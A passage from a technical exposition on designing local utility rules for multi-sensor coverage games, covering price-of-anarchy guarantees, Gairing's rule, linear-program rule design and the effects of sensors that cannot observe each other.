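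Paccagnan and colleagues prove that equal sharing achieves this limit. Marginal contributions do worse. For w(j) = j², their formula gives 1/(2n − 1) of the optimum, about 5% for ten sensors. With two sensors, both can remain on a cell worth 1, where W is 4 and each contributes 3. Moving together to a cell worth 3 would raise W to 12, but a sensor that moved there alone would still contribute only 3, so neither gains by moving.

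Energy costs can also invalidate the guarantee of one half, even when coverage has diminishing returns. If W is coverage minus energy cost, adding a sensor can lower W, so the monotonicity step fails. Suppose X and Y are each worth 10. Sensor 1 can watch either at a cost of 9, and sensor 2 can watch X for free or switch off. If sensor 1 is on X and sensor 2 is off, W is 10 − 9 = 1. This is an equilibrium because sensor 2 would add nothing by joining sensor 1, and sensor 1 would contribute 1 on either cell. The optimum has sensor 1 on Y and sensor 2 on X, which gives W = 20 − 9 = 11. As sensor 1's cost approaches 10, the ratio of equilibrium W to optimal W approaches zero. A designer who cares about energy should include it in W, but doing so loses the guarantee.

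### Identical sensors under equal sharing

Marden and Wierman derive a sharper bound for n sensors that each watch one sector, choose from the same list, have the same detection probability p and receive equal shares:

W(a) / W(a*) ≥ 1 / [ m/n + (1 − (1 − p)^(n−m)) / (1 − (1 − p)^n) ].

For p = 1, m is n − 1. For p < 1, with L = log(1/(1 − p)), it is

m = n − log( nL / (1 − (1 − p)^n) ) / L.

The formula describes a case where all n sensors are on one valuable cell. Each receives 1/n of the covered value and would receive the same amount alone on any other cell, so none gains by leaving. But if m of them moved to separate cells, each would cover value equal to 1/n of the original total, and the remaining n − m would still cover most of the crowded cell. The formula uses the m that maximises this improvement.

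For perfect sensors, the bound simplifies to n/(2n − 1), which is 2/3 for two sensors and approaches one half as n grows. For 100 sensors with p = 0.25, m is about 88 and the bound is about 0.54.

To see how close typical equilibria come to this bound, Marden and Wierman simulated 100 such sensors and 25 sectors. They drew random values of up to 6 for two sectors, up to 3 for four, and up to 1 for the other 19. The sensors settled at an equilibrium within the 400 time steps shown. Marden and Wierman give its efficiency as 0.936, but their graph shows W as 11.46 at the equilibrium and 12.81 at the optimum, a ratio of 0.895. Both figures are far above 0.54, but they come from a single set of sector values.

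Using marginal contributions as utilities would have avoided the remaining loss. These sensors are interchangeable, watch one sector each and choose from the same list of sectors, so every equilibrium would have been optimal. Equal sharing is hard to justify here unless the utilities have to add up to W.

### What a worst-case ratio tells a designer

A guarantee of one half holds on every terrain, but it doesn't determine the result on a particular terrain or which of two utilities will do better there. Marginal contributions and equal shares have the same general guarantee under simple coverage, yet each does better than the other in one of the two example games.

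A utility design with a better guarantee doesn't always perform better. Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *The Importance of System-Level Information in Multiagent Systems Design*, compare a fixed design with one that adjusts as the sensors learn. The adjusting design's guarantee is at least as good, but each design beats the other on some problems. A designer also has to decide how much the best equilibrium matters compared with the worst. Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017) study this trade-off for coverage in *Multiagent Maximum Coverage Problems*.

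Once the sensors have settled, the designer can replace the general ratio with one for the actual layout. Vetta's proof shows that the best W is at most W(a) + Σ U_i(a), so the layout achieves at least the fraction

W(a) / [W(a) + Σ U_i(a)].

The sensors' utilities are already known, so this calculation doesn't require finding the optimum. It is most informative when coverage overlaps heavily. If four sensors with p = 0.5 cover every cell, a cell worth 10 yields 9.375 and each sensor there contributes 0.625, so the layout achieves at least 9.375/11.875, or 79%, of the best possible W. At (X, Z) in the running example, the guaranteed fraction is 11/22, no better than the general guarantee.

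### Whether bad equilibria are rare or fragile

A common objection to worst-case ratios is that they come from games too contrived to matter. Paccagnan and colleagues tested 100,000 random games with ten sensors, 11 cells and p = 0.8. Each sensor had two randomly chosen single-cell options, and the researchers found each game's worst equilibrium by exhaustive search. With marginal contributions, the lowest ratio was 0.715, against a theoretical worst case of 0.556. With equal shares, the figures were 0.744 and 0.568. The researchers attribute part of the gap to the restricted structure of the test games. Random values are also a poor substitute for real terrain, where neighbouring cells may have similar values and sensors may have related blind spots.

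Mildly poor equilibria are not rare, even with random values. If the values of X, Y and Z in the running example are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, X is the most valuable cell a third of the time. Both (Y, X) and (X, Z) are then equilibria, and one is worse than the other. A ratio below 0.6 also requires Y and Z to have very different values, so its probability is only 1 in 45, or about 2%.

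The poor equilibrium can also depend on nearly perfect detection. With the original values of 10, 9 and 1, sensor 2 contributes p on Z but would contribute 10p(1 − p) if it joined sensor 1 on X. Joining is better whenever p is below 0.9. In that case (X, Z) is no longer an equilibrium, and every equilibrium is optimal.

In *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, Hill, Collins and Brown (2026) study users of shared resources, such as roads, who minimise their own costs and may have to pay tolls. They prove that in any game that reaches the worst-case ratio, every user is indifferent between their equilibrium action and their action in the optimum. Vartika Singh and Philip Brown showed the same in 2025 for resource allocation games in which agents maximise payoffs, as sensors do. Hill and colleagues infer that worst-case equilibria are likely to be rare,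 and that agents could avoid them by choosing at random among equally good actions.

For marginal contributions, Vetta's proof leads to the same conclusion. An equilibrium a has exactly half of the best W only if all four steps of the proof are equalities, so no sensor would lose anything by switching alone to its action in the optimum a*. If the sensors' losses from these separate switches add up to M, the bound improves to W(a*) ≤ 2W(a) − M. At (X, Z) in the running example, each sensor would lose 1, so M is 2 and W(a) must be at least (19 + 2)/2 = 10.5, compared with its actual value of 11.

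But only the exact worst case needs ties. If X, Y and Z are worth 100, 99 and 1, (X, Z) yields 101 out of a possible 199, a ratio of 0.51. Each sensor would lose 1 by moving, so choosing at random among equally good actions never moves them, and small errors in the cell values don't remove the equilibrium. The worst case's dependence on ties is therefore a good reason to doubt that a system will end up at exactly one half, but it gives little reason to expect a much higher ratio.

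Some poor equilibria are easy to escape. *Achieving Robust Performance using Minimal Communication in Resource Allocation Games* (Collins, Hill and Brown, 2026) considers simple coverage by sensors that watch one cell each and use marginal contributions as their utilities. It assumes that the sensors' lists allow a layout with no duplication. If some sensors duplicate each other at an equilibrium, a series of moves that lower no sensor's utility leads to an equilibrium that covers all the same cells and at least one more.

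Suppose sensor 1 can watch only X, sensor 2 can watch X or Y, and sensor 3 can watch Y or Z. If sensors 1 and 2 are on X and sensor 3 is on Y, no sensor gains by moving. But sensor 2 contributes nothing on X, so it can move to Y without losing utility. Sensor 3 then contributes nothing on Y and gains by moving to Z, and the sensors now cover all three cells.

The method removes duplication but does not help at (X, Z), where the sensors already watch different cells and each would lose by moving. Collins and colleagues point out that a planner can efficiently compute the best layout when each sensor watches one cell. The loss at (X, Z) therefore comes from the sensors deciding separately, and a planner with the necessary information could avoid it.

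In *The Price of Anarchy is Fragile in Single-Selection Coverage Games*, Seaton and Brown (2021) study games in which some sensors cannot see the others and choose a cell by its full value. They measure fragility by how much the cell values would have to rise, in total, for the best layout to become an equilibrium. They prove that games with very bad equilibria need only a small increase.

A small increase may leave the bad equilibrium in place. In the earlier example, ten sensors that ignore each other choose between a common cell worth 10 and private cells worth 9. Raising the value of nine private cells to 10 makes the best layout an equilibrium with W = 100, but having all ten sensors on the common cell remains an equilibrium with W = 10. Something must then prompt the sensors to try the alternative. In one of Seaton and Brown's simulations, adding randomness to the choices raised average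 coverage from 9% to 46% of the optimum.

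## Computing the local utility with the best worst-case guarantee

Under simple coverage, marginal contributions and equal shares both guarantee half the best possible W, however many sensors there are. A different utility rule raises this guarantee to about 63%. Its utilities neither rise and fall with W nor add up to W, so it lacks both properties that make the other two rules attractive.

The running example shows why giving up alignment can help. With equal shares, sensor 2 joins sensor 1 on X, which leads the sensors from (X, Z) to (Y, X). An aligned utility never rewards that first step, because it lowers W from 11 to 10. Any rule with f(2) above 0.1 rewards it, but a large f(2) also causes crowding, as with the cells worth 10 and 4. The best rule balances the risk of crowding against that of getting stuck in an allocation like (X, Z).

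### Gairing's rule

Gairing (2010), in *Covering Games*, found the best balance for simple coverage when each sensor may have its own list of options. If any number of sensors might watch the same cell, the rule is

f(j) = (j − 1)! · [e − (1/0! + 1/1! + … + 1/(j − 1)!)] / (e − 1).

Its first five values are 1, 0.418, 0.254, 0.180 and 0.139. Two sensors covering the same cell together receive about 84% of its value, three receive 76%, and the total approaches 58% as the number of sensors grows. With equal shares the total is always 100%, and with marginal contributions it is zero whenever two or more sensors cover the cell.

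Every equilibrium under Gairing's rule achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best W, or about 0.632. If the designer knows that at most k sensors can watch any one cell, a slightly different rule guarantees

1 − 1 / [1/((k − 1)(k − 1)!) + 1/0! + 1/1! + … + 1/(k − 1)!].

This is 2/3 for k = 2, 7/11 for k = 3 and 0.633 for k = 4, so nearly all of the decline towards 0.632 happens by the fourth sensor. (Paccagnan and Marden print the formula without the term 1/0!, which would turn 7/11 into 3/7.)

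Gairing also used a tree-shaped game to prove that no other choice of f(j) can do better. For k = 3, the tree has 11 cells, each worth 1. The top cell has two cells below it, each of those has two, and each of these four has one. Each link between two cells represents a sensor that can watch either of them, and one more sensor can watch only the top cell.

Suppose every sensor on a link watches its upper cell. The top cell then has three sensors, the two cells below it have two each, the next four have one each, and the bottom four have none. A sensor that moved down would share its new cell with as many others as before, so it would gain nothing, whatever the values of f. This layout is therefore an equilibrium under every rule, and it covers seven cells. If all the sensors on links watched their lower cells instead, all 11 cells would be covered. Larger trees of the same kind bring the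 ratio down to 1 − 1/e.

This guarantee matches Feige's limit for efficient central methods. Gairing's rule achieves it even when the sensors' lists differ, while the greedy algorithm guarantees only one half in that case. Letting the sensors choose for themselves therefore gives the same worst-case guarantee as the best efficient planner.

That comparison assumes the sensors reach an equilibrium in reasonable time. Gairing proved that, for every rule in which f is not constant, finding one is PLS-complete when cell values can be arbitrarily large. An efficient method would also solve a whole class of local-search problems with no known efficient method. Gairing's remedy is to set f(j) to zero beyond some fixed number of sensors. If the cell values are whole numbers, the number of moves then grows only in proportion to their total.

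This shortcut lowers the guarantee only slightly. Cutting the rule off after three sensors and choosing the best remaining values gives 1, 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0 and so on, with a guarantee of 0.625 for any number of sensors. Cutting it off after four raises the guarantee to 0.631.

### Turning every possible game into one linear program

Gairing's formula applies only to simple coverage. For any w, including the one for detection, Paccagnan and colleagues compute the best rule with a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Finding this rule is difficult because the price of anarchy covers infinitely many games, with every possible set of cells and list of options.

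In any of these games, we can delete all of each sensor's actions except the one it uses in the worst equilibrium and the one it uses in the best layout. This leaves each sensor with at most two actions. The equilibrium is still an equilibrium, because the sensors have fewer alternatives, and the ratio of the two values of W is unchanged. The designer therefore only needs to consider games with at most two actions per sensor.

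In such a game, three numbers describe everything that matters about a cell apart from its value:

- a is the number of sensors that watch it only in the equilibrium;
- x is the number that watch it in both layouts;
- b is the number that watch it only in the best layout.

In the running example, the equilibrium is (X, Z) and the best layout is (Y, X), so cell X has the triple (1, 0, 1), Z has (1, 0, 0) and Y has (0, 0, 1).

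Let θ(a, x, b) be the total value of all cells with a given triple. Summing over the triples gives

W at the equilibrium = Σ θ(a, x, b) · w(a + x),

W at the best layout = Σ θ(a, x, b) · w(b + x).

At an equilibrium, no sensor gains by switching alone to its other action. A sensor that leaves a cell gives up f(a + x) of its value, and one that arrives receives f(a + x + 1). Adding up all the sensors' separate losses gives the condition

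Σ θ(a, x, b) · [a · f(a + x) − b · f(a + x + 1)] ≥ 0.

The program sets W at the equilibrium to 1 and finds the values of θ that maximise W at the best layout. The price of anarchy is 1 divided by that maximum.

A single condition on the sum of the losses is looser than one condition per sensor. In the running example, the sum is 10 · [f(1) − f(2)] + f(1) − 9 · f(1), which is 2 − 10 · f(2) when f(1) = 1. It is non-negative when f(2) is at most 0.2, although sensor 2 stays on Z only if f(2) is at most 0.1. But Paccagnan and colleagues prove that the looser condition does not change the worst case over the whole family. Given any solution of the program, one can build a game in which the sensors take turns in every role, so each has an equal share of the total loss.

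To find the best rule, the designer solves a companion program whose unknowns are f(1) to f(n) and a number μ:

minimise μ, subject to w(b + x) − μ · w(a + x) + a · f(a + x) − b · f(a + x + 1) ≤ 0 for every triple.

Here w(0), f(0) and f(n + 1) count as zero. For each cell, we multiply the constraint for its triple by the cell's value, then add up the results. This gives an inequality in which the best W, minus μ times the equilibrium W, plus the sensors' total loss from switching, is at most zero. The total loss is never negative at an equilibrium, so the best W is at most μ times the equilibrium W, and the guarantee is 1/μ.

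With n sensors, the program has n + 1 unknowns and needs only 2n² + 1 constraints, or 201 for ten sensors and 20,001 for a hundred. Its size does not depend on the number of cells or the length of the sensors' lists, because the designer doesn't need to know either.

### Three sensors by hand

For three sensors and simple coverage, three of the 19 constraints determine the answer. We set f(1) = 1 and write χ for μ − 1.

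| Triple (a, x, b) | Constraint |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | f(1) − f(2) ≤ χ |
| (2, 0, 1) | 2f(2) − f(3) ≤ χ |
| (2, 1, 0) | 2f(3) ≤ χ |

The top row requires f(2) to be at least 1 − χ. The middle row then requires f(3) to be at least 2(1 − χ) − χ = 2 − 3χ. Substituting this into the bottom row gives 4 − 6χ ≤ χ, so χ is at least 4/7. At χ = 4/7, all three constraints hold with equality, which gives f(2) = 3/7 and f(3) = 2/7. The guarantee is 1/(1 + 4/7) = 7/11, or about 0.636, the same as in the tree.

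Paccagnan and colleagues also give a formula for the guarantee of any rule whose values f(j) never increase with j. Under simple coverage with n sensors, the guarantee is 1/(1 + χ), where χ is the largest of (n − 1) · f(n) and the values of j · f(j) − f(j + 1) for j from 1 to n − 1. For three sensors, the quantities compared to find χ are the left-hand sides of the same three constraints.

| Rule | f(1), f(2), f(3) | f(1) − f(2) | 2f(2) − f(3) | 2f(3) | Guarantee |
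|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| Equal share | 1, 1/2, 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| Optimal rule | 1, 3/7, 2/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 | 7/11 = 0.636 |

Marginal contributions do badly on f(1) − f(2), because a sensor gains nothing by joining an occupied cell and so never prompts the other sensor to leave. Equal shares do badly on 2f(3), which measures crowding. If three sensors are on a common cell worth 3 and each has a private cell worth 1, none gains by leaving, so W can stay at 3 although the best layout is worth 5. Under the optimal rule, the worst game of this kind has a common cell worth 7 and private cells worth 2, which gives a ratio of 7/11.

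### Why the usual proof method misses this rule

Researchers usually bound the price of anarchy with a smoothness argument, a general version of Vetta's proof. They look for numbers λ and μ such that, for any two layouts a and a′,

Σ U_i(a′_i, a_−i) ≥ λ · W(a′) − μ · W(a).

If the utilities never add up to more than W, every equilibrium then achieves at least λ/(1 + μ) of the best W. (This μ is unrelated to the one in the linear program.)

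Lowering the sensors' utilities makes the left-hand side smaller, so it can never improve a smoothness bound. A designer seeking the best smoothness bound will therefore always choose equal shares, which use up all of W. For simple coverage, that bound is one half. Paccagnan and colleagues show that the method cannot prove more than one half for Gairing's rule either, although that rule's true guarantee is 0.632.

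The argument goes wrong where it replaces the sum of the utilities at the equilibrium with W. When three sensors all choose the cell worth 7 under the optimal rule, they receive 2 each, for a total of 6, but the argument uses 7. The difference matters because a sensor with a lower utility at the equilibrium is more likely to gain by moving, which is how the rule removes bad equilibria. The linear program uses the actual utilities. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) develops a generalised smoothness condition that does not limit the sum of the utilities, and its bounds are exact for games of this kind.

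### Two tests of the optimal rule

Paccagnan and colleagues found that the rule with the best worst-case guarantee also did best in the test of 100,000 random games described earlier, which models vehicles choosing targets with p = 0.8.

| Rule | Guarantee | Lowest ratio observed |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 0.556 | 0.715 |
| Equal share | 0.568 | 0.744 |
| Optimal rule | 0.688 | 0.802 |

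The optimal rule also had an advantage beyond the single worst game. For any ratio up to 0.95, fewer games ended at or below that ratio under the optimal rule than under either of the others. Above 0.95, it had no consistent lead. The design method does not guarantee this broader advantage, because it optimises only the worst case.

The other test was on data caching, where local stations store popular files so that the network does not have to send them repeatedly. In this coverage problem, the stations are the sensors and the files are the cells. The researchers placed 100 stations and 1,000 files at random on an 800 × 800 grid. Each station could store five files, chosen from those requested within a distance of 200. The r-th most popular file had a request rate of 1/r^α, with α between 0.6 and 0.9. W was the total request rate of the stored files.

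Over 100,000 instances, the stations reached better equilibria with Gairing's rule than with equal shares, both on average and in the worst cases. Gairing's rule did not slow convergence. At α = 0.7, the stations needed an average of 5.4 rounds of updates with Gairing's rule and 5.6 with equal shares, and never more than 11.

The problem was too large for the researchers to find the best layout, so they divided W by the total request rate of all 1,000 files. This understates the stations' performance, because 100 stations with room for five files each can store at most half of the files. At α = 0.7, even the 500 most popular files account for about 79% of requests. The comparison between the two rules is still fair, since both have the same denominator. But the test did not include marginal contributions, the simplest aligned rule, so it does not show whether the new rule also beats that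 one in a crowded network.

### The best layout may stop being an equilibrium

Gairing's rule has a better guarantee, but the best layout may not be an equilibrium under it. In the earlier example with cells worth 10 and 4, a sensor that joins the other on the better cell receives 4.18, more than the 4 it would get alone on the other cell. Both sensors therefore end up on the better cell, as they do with equal shares.

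Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, prove that no rule of the form f(j) avoids this conflict. For rules whose values never rise with j, they show that the price of stability under simple coverage is the smallest value of

1 / [1 + (j − 1) · f(j)]

over all possible numbers of sensors j on a cell. The formula describes a common cell worth 1 and j sensors that each have a private cell worth slightly less than f(j). All of them prefer the common cell, so the only equilibrium has W = 1, while the best layout is worth almost 1 + (j − 1) · f(j). The price of stability is therefore 1 only if f(j) is zero for every j above 1, which is the marginal contribution. Its price of anarchy is one half.

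A designer who wants a price of anarchy of α, somewhere between 1/2 and 1 − 1/e, can get the best possible price of stability by setting f(1) = 1 and then calculating

f(j + 1) = j · f(j) − (1/α − 1), or zero if this is negative.

For α = 0.6, this gives 1, 1/3, 0, 0 and so on, with a price of stability of 0.75. For α = 0.625, it gives 1, 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0 and so on, which is Gairing's rule cut off after three sensors, and the price of stability is 0.71. At the maximum, α = 1 − 1/e, the price of stability also falls to 1 − 1/e, so gaining the last percentage point of the worst-case guarantee lowers the best-case guarantee by eight points.

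Extra information can remove the conflict. Ramaswamy and colleagues let each sensor compare the value of the best cell on its own list that no other sensor covers with the value of the best uncovered cell that a chain of moves could reach. In such a chain, the sensor takes over another's cell, that sensor takes over a third one's, and so on. If the cell on its own list is worth at least as much, the sensor uses its marginal contribution. Otherwise it uses Gairing's rule. The price of stability is then 1, and the price of anarchy is still 1 − 1/e.

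In the running example at (X, Z), sensor 2's best uncovered option is Z, worth 1, but if it took over X, sensor 1 could move to cover Y, worth 9. Sensor 2 therefore uses Gairing's rule, under which it receives 4.18 on X, and moves there. In the example with cells worth 10 and 4, sensors on separate cells have no better uncovered cell to reach, so they use marginal contributions and stay apart. Both examples now end at the best layout, but sensors have to pass on information about cells they cannot watch themselves.

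### When sensors have time for only a few updates

All these guarantees apply once the sensors have settled. *Optimal Design of Best Response Dynamics in Resource Allocation Games* (Konda, Chandan and colleagues, 2022) studies sensors that may have to stop earlier. The sensors start out watching nothing, and then each one in turn chooses its best action. A round ends when every sensor has chosen once.

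Gairing's rule can perform badly over a single round. Suppose that sensor 1 can watch only a common cell worth 100, and that sensors 2 to 5 can each watch either this cell or its own private cell, worth 41, 25, 18 and 13 respectively. Sensor 2 would receive 41.8 on the common cell, so it joins sensor 1. Sensors 3, 4 and 5 would then receive 25.4, 18.02 and 13.9 there, so they join too. After one round W is 100, although the best layout is worth 197. By the next round, the shares of sensors 2 and 3 have shrunk, so they leave for their private cells, which raises W to 166.

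Longer versions of this example make the ratio after one round arbitrarily small. The i-th sensor to arrive compares the value of its private cell with f(i), so the coverage at risk grows with the sum f(1) + f(2) + f(3) + …, which has no upper limit for Gairing's rule. At an equilibrium, however, each of the j sensors on a cell receives f(j). Konda and colleagues compute the best rule for one round with another linear program, which replaces the j · f(j) in the equilibrium version with f(1) + … + f(j).

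For simple coverage, marginal contributions give the best one-round guarantee, which is one half. Konda and colleagues also calculate the best one-round guarantee compatible with any given price of anarchy. The table compares rules for simple coverage with any number of sensors. The two middle rules achieve the best possible combination on both trade-offs.

| Values of f(1), f(2), f(3), … | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium | After one round |
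|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, … (marginal contribution) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1/3, 0, … | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 1, 0.4, 0.2, 0, … | 0.625 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 1, 0.418, 0.254, 0.180, … (Gairing) | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, … (equal share) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

More rounds do not raise the best achievable guarantee. If a designer knows only that returns diminish, no rule can guarantee more than half of the best W after any fixed number of rounds. This is compatible with Gairing's 0.632, which applies once a game has settled, because whatever number of rounds is fixed, some games take longer to settle.

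The differences were much smaller in a simulation of sensor coverage. Konda and colleagues generated 100 problems with 20 sensors, 30 cells and p = 0.5, in which each sensor chose between two pairs of neighbouring cells. After one round, the worst result was better under the one-round rule than under the equilibrium-optimal rule or W itself. The averages were close throughout, and coverage hardly changed after the second round. In networks like these, the choice of rule matters mainly for avoiding an unusually bad result.

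### Objectives and sensor numbers that the designer does not know exactly

The linear program requires the designer to know w. If cells differ in how easily sensors detect events there, each detection probability needs its own program, which becomes slow for long lists of probabilities and large groups. Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2021), in *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions*, give an explicit method instead. It turns any w with diminishing returns into a rule with a guarantee of at least 1 − c/e, where the curvature c measures how much the returns diminish:

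c = 1 − [w(n) − w(n − 1)] / w(1).

If every extra sensor adds as much as the one before, c is 0 and every equilibrium is optimal. For simple coverage, c is 1 and the guarantee is again Gairing's 1 − 1/e. For detection with p = 0.5 and ten sensors, c is 0.998, so the guarantee is only slightly better than for perfect sensors. In practice, the universal version of the method, which assumes only that c is at most 1, performs better than its guarantee. For the vehicle-target problem, Chandan and colleagues found that its price of anarchy was close to that of the rule designed for the exact detection probability.

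The designer may not know how many sensors could end up on one cell. Paccagnan and Marden show that it is safest to design for the highest possible number. Designing for a lower number gains less if the guess is right than it loses if the guess is wrong. A rule designed for at most two sensors per cell guarantees 0.667 if that limit is correct. If up to ten sensors can share a cell, its guarantee falls to about 0.59, even with the best choice of f for three or more sensors, whereas a rule designed for ten guarantees 0.632.

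Two extensions from 2026 use the same reduction to two actions per sensor. Singh and Brown give a separate triple to each group of sensors with the same view of the others, so the program can handle missing communication. Hill and colleagues, working on tolls, add a constraint that the users' total loss from switching is at least a chosen amount, and calculate how much the guarantee improves as that amount grows.

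### Choosing a rule

Marginal contributions are the best choice when interchangeable sensors each watch one cell chosen from a shared list, because every equilibrium is then optimal. They also suit a system whose learning rule can find the best equilibrium, and simple coverage tasks that leave time for only one round of updates.

If sensors have different lists and will stop at whichever equilibrium they reach first, the rule 1, 0.4, 0.2, 0 is a sensible default for simple coverage. Its guarantee is within one percentage point of the maximum, and it does better than Gairing's rule both at the best equilibrium and after one round. For detection with a known p, the designer should solve the linear program with the largest plausible number of sensors. If p varies widely between cells, the universal method of Chandan and colleagues is more practical.

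Equal shares are optimal when at most two sensors can watch the same cell, since f(2) is then 1/2, and when returns increase. Otherwise, they are mainly useful when the utilities represent real payments.

The rules based on f(j) do not suit a mix of good and poor sensors. For such a mix, utilities based on marginal contributions still guarantee half of the optimal coverage. A designer who has maps of the likely terrain should simulate several rules on them before choosing one.

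## Sensors that cannot see each other's choices

The utilities described so far assume that a sensor knows which of its possible cells other sensors are watching. A broken radio, jamming or a hill can take this knowledge away, even within the normal communication range. The sensor then has to calculate its utility from the sensors it can still see, where "seeing" a sensor means receiving its current choice. Most research assumes that it treats all the others as absent, so its marginal contribution becomes

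U_i(a) = W(a_i, the visible sensors' actions) − W(the visible sensors' actions).

A sensor that sees no others chooses the action with the highest full value. When returns diminish, this value is never lower than the action's true contribution and is often higher, so sensors tend to duplicate each other's work.

Visibility can be one-way, because a sensor may be able to transmit but not receive. The running example therefore has four possible networks.

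| Who sees whom | Equilibria | W |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sees the other | (X, X) | 10 |
| Only sensor 2 sees sensor 1 | (X, Z) | 11 |
| Only sensor 1 sees sensor 2 | (Y, X) | 19 |
| Each sees the other | (Y, X) and (X, Z) | 19 or 11 |

The two networks with a single link yield 11 and 19. Sensor 1 has a good alternative to X and sensor 2 does not, so the information is much more useful to sensor 1. With both links, the sensors may stop at (X, Z), so having both is riskier than having only the better one.

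Sensors can guess what unseen sensors are doing instead of treating them as absent. Wesley and Brown (2026), in *Toward Understanding the Value of Anarchy*, mention earlier work in which each sensor has a function for making this guess. If sensor 1 assumes that sensor 2 is on X, it goes to Y, and W is 19 without any links. But if each assumes that the other is on X, they end up at (Y, Z) with W = 10. A good guess requires knowledge of the terrain that a designer may not have.

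### When sensors never settle

With both links, W is a potential for the game. If only sensor 1 sees sensor 2, the game has no potential. Suppose the sensors move through all four layouts, from (X, X) to (Y, X), (Y, Z), (X, Z) and back to (X, X). The moving sensor's calculated utility changes by +9, −9, +1 and +9. A potential would have to change by the same amounts, and these would have to sum to zero because the sensors end where they started, but they sum to 10. In the last move, sensor 2's calculated utility rises by 9 while W falls from 11 to 10.

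The game still has an equilibrium, because sensor 2 chooses X whatever sensor 1 does, and sensor 1 can then choose its best response. The same reasoning works for any network in which following the links never leads back to the starting sensor. Each sensor chooses after all the sensors it can see, and later choices don't affect its utility. *Congestion Games on Weighted Directed Graphs, with Applications to Spectrum Sharing* (2012) uses this argument for radio users who share channels. Seaton and Brown give a similar argument for networks where some sensors see no others and the rest see every other sensor. Once the first group has picked its best cells, the rest play an ordinary potential game with those choices fixed.

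Loops of one-way links can leave a game without an equilibrium. In an example by Wesley and Brown, three sensors each watch one of two cells, worth 1 and 0.01. Sensor A sees only C, C sees only B, and B sees only A. Each sensor does best by watching the cell that the sensor it sees is not watching. With only two cells, all three cannot do this at once, so at least one can always do better by switching. If they take turns, they switch forever, although both cells remain covered once all three have chosen.

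Two-way links avoid this problem in simple coverage when each sensor watches one cell and uses its marginal contribution as its utility. A sensor gains only by moving to a cell where it sees no other sensor. Because links are two-way, no sensor in that cell sees it either, so the move lowers no other sensor's utility. Each such move therefore raises the sum of the utilities, and the sensors must eventually stop moving. For radio channels, *Spectrum Sharing as Network Congestion Games* (2009) similarly proves that equilibria exist on certain two-way networks, such as trees, and gives counterexamples with one-way links.

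To find out how often sensors fail to settle, Wesley and Brown generated 18,000 random coverage problems with two to six sensors and two to nine cells. They then removed links from each problem one at a time until none remained, producing about 270,000 problems in total. In 3.93% of these, the sensors' worst result was half of the best W or less. With every link in place, no equilibrium fell below 0.515 of the best W.

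Of the 77,364 problems whose full-information version had equilibria of different values, about 5.85% had no equilibrium with some links removed. Missing equilibria were more common when each sensor could watch more of the cells. Removing further links eventually broke every loop and restored an equilibrium.

Wesley and Brown report that sensors taking turns did better than the average equilibrium, even with missing links. But they counted the average as zero for problems that have no equilibrium, which exaggerates this advantage. In their three-sensor example, the sensors cover everything even though they never settle on fixed choices.

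### How far the guarantee falls

Grimsman, Seaton and colleagues (2020), in *The Cost of Denied Observation in Multiagent Submodular Optimization*, distinguish two kinds of sensor that cannot see other sensors' choices. A blind sensor's choices are still visible to others, as with a camera that can transmit but not receive. An isolated sensor's choices are hidden from others too. A normal sensor sees the choices of every other sensor except the isolated ones.

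Singh and Brown prove that, under simple coverage, one missing link lowers the best possible guarantee from about 63% to 50%, whichever utility rules the designer chooses. Suppose sensor P can watch only a common cell worth 10, while sensor Q can watch either that cell or a private cell worth 10. If Q cannot see P's choice, any rule gives Q the same utility, 10 · f(1), on both cells. Q may therefore stay on the common cell, which leaves W at 10 instead of 20. The 50% guarantee is a worst case over all possible terrains, and a missing link does no harm if the two sensors can never watch the same cell.

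The same example extends to k blind or isolated sensors among n. Each of them has a private cell worth 10, and a normal sensor takes P's role. If they all watch the common cell, W is 10 instead of 10(k + 1). If there are no normal sensors, the best layout uses one of the blind or isolated sensors to cover the common cell, so the ratio is 1/n. No utility rule can guarantee more than the larger of 1/(1 + k) and 1/n.

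Singh and Brown prove that marginal contributions achieve this limit if at least one of the k sensors is blind. With four blind sensors among 20, for example, every equilibrium achieves at least one fifth of the best W. (Their introduction gives one half for a network with one blind, one isolated and two normal sensors, but their theorem gives one third.)

These ratios hold only when each private cell is worth as much as the common one. If three blind sensors have private cells worth only 80% of the common cell, the ratio is 1/3.4, or about 0.29, instead of 0.25. Seaton and Brown prove a general lower bound for sensors that watch one cell each. Let the most valuable cell be worth 1, and let D be the smallest total increase in cell values that would make the best layout an equilibrium. The ratio is then at least the smaller of 1/2 and 1/(1 + k − D). In this example, D is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6.

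If k of the n sensors are isolated and the rest are normal, marginal contributions guarantee only 1/(2 + k) of the best W, or 1/n if that is larger. The best W is at most the normal sensors' best coverage as a group plus the best coverage of each isolated sensor alone. At an equilibrium, the normal sensors achieve at least half of their best group coverage and each isolated sensor already takes its best action, so the best W is at most 2 + k times the current W. If the normal sensors use Gairing's rule, the 2 becomes e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. With one isolated sensor, this raises the guarantee from 0.33 to about 0.39.

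Losing links does much less damage if at least one sensor in every pair still sees the other. Singh and Brown prove that marginal contributions then still guarantee one half under simple coverage, because both conditions of Vetta's argument hold. First, a sensor that cannot see others never underestimates its contribution. Second, when two sensors share a cell, at least one of them sees the other and receives nothing for that cell, so the utilities add up to no more than W.

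Half of the links are therefore enough. With twenty sensors, the guarantee holds with 190 of the 380 possible one-way links, provided there is one for each pair. However, the theorem covers only games that have an equilibrium. The loop of sensors A, B and C meets the condition on pairs but has no equilibrium. A designer can prevent such loops by ranking the sensors and letting each one see all those ranked above it.

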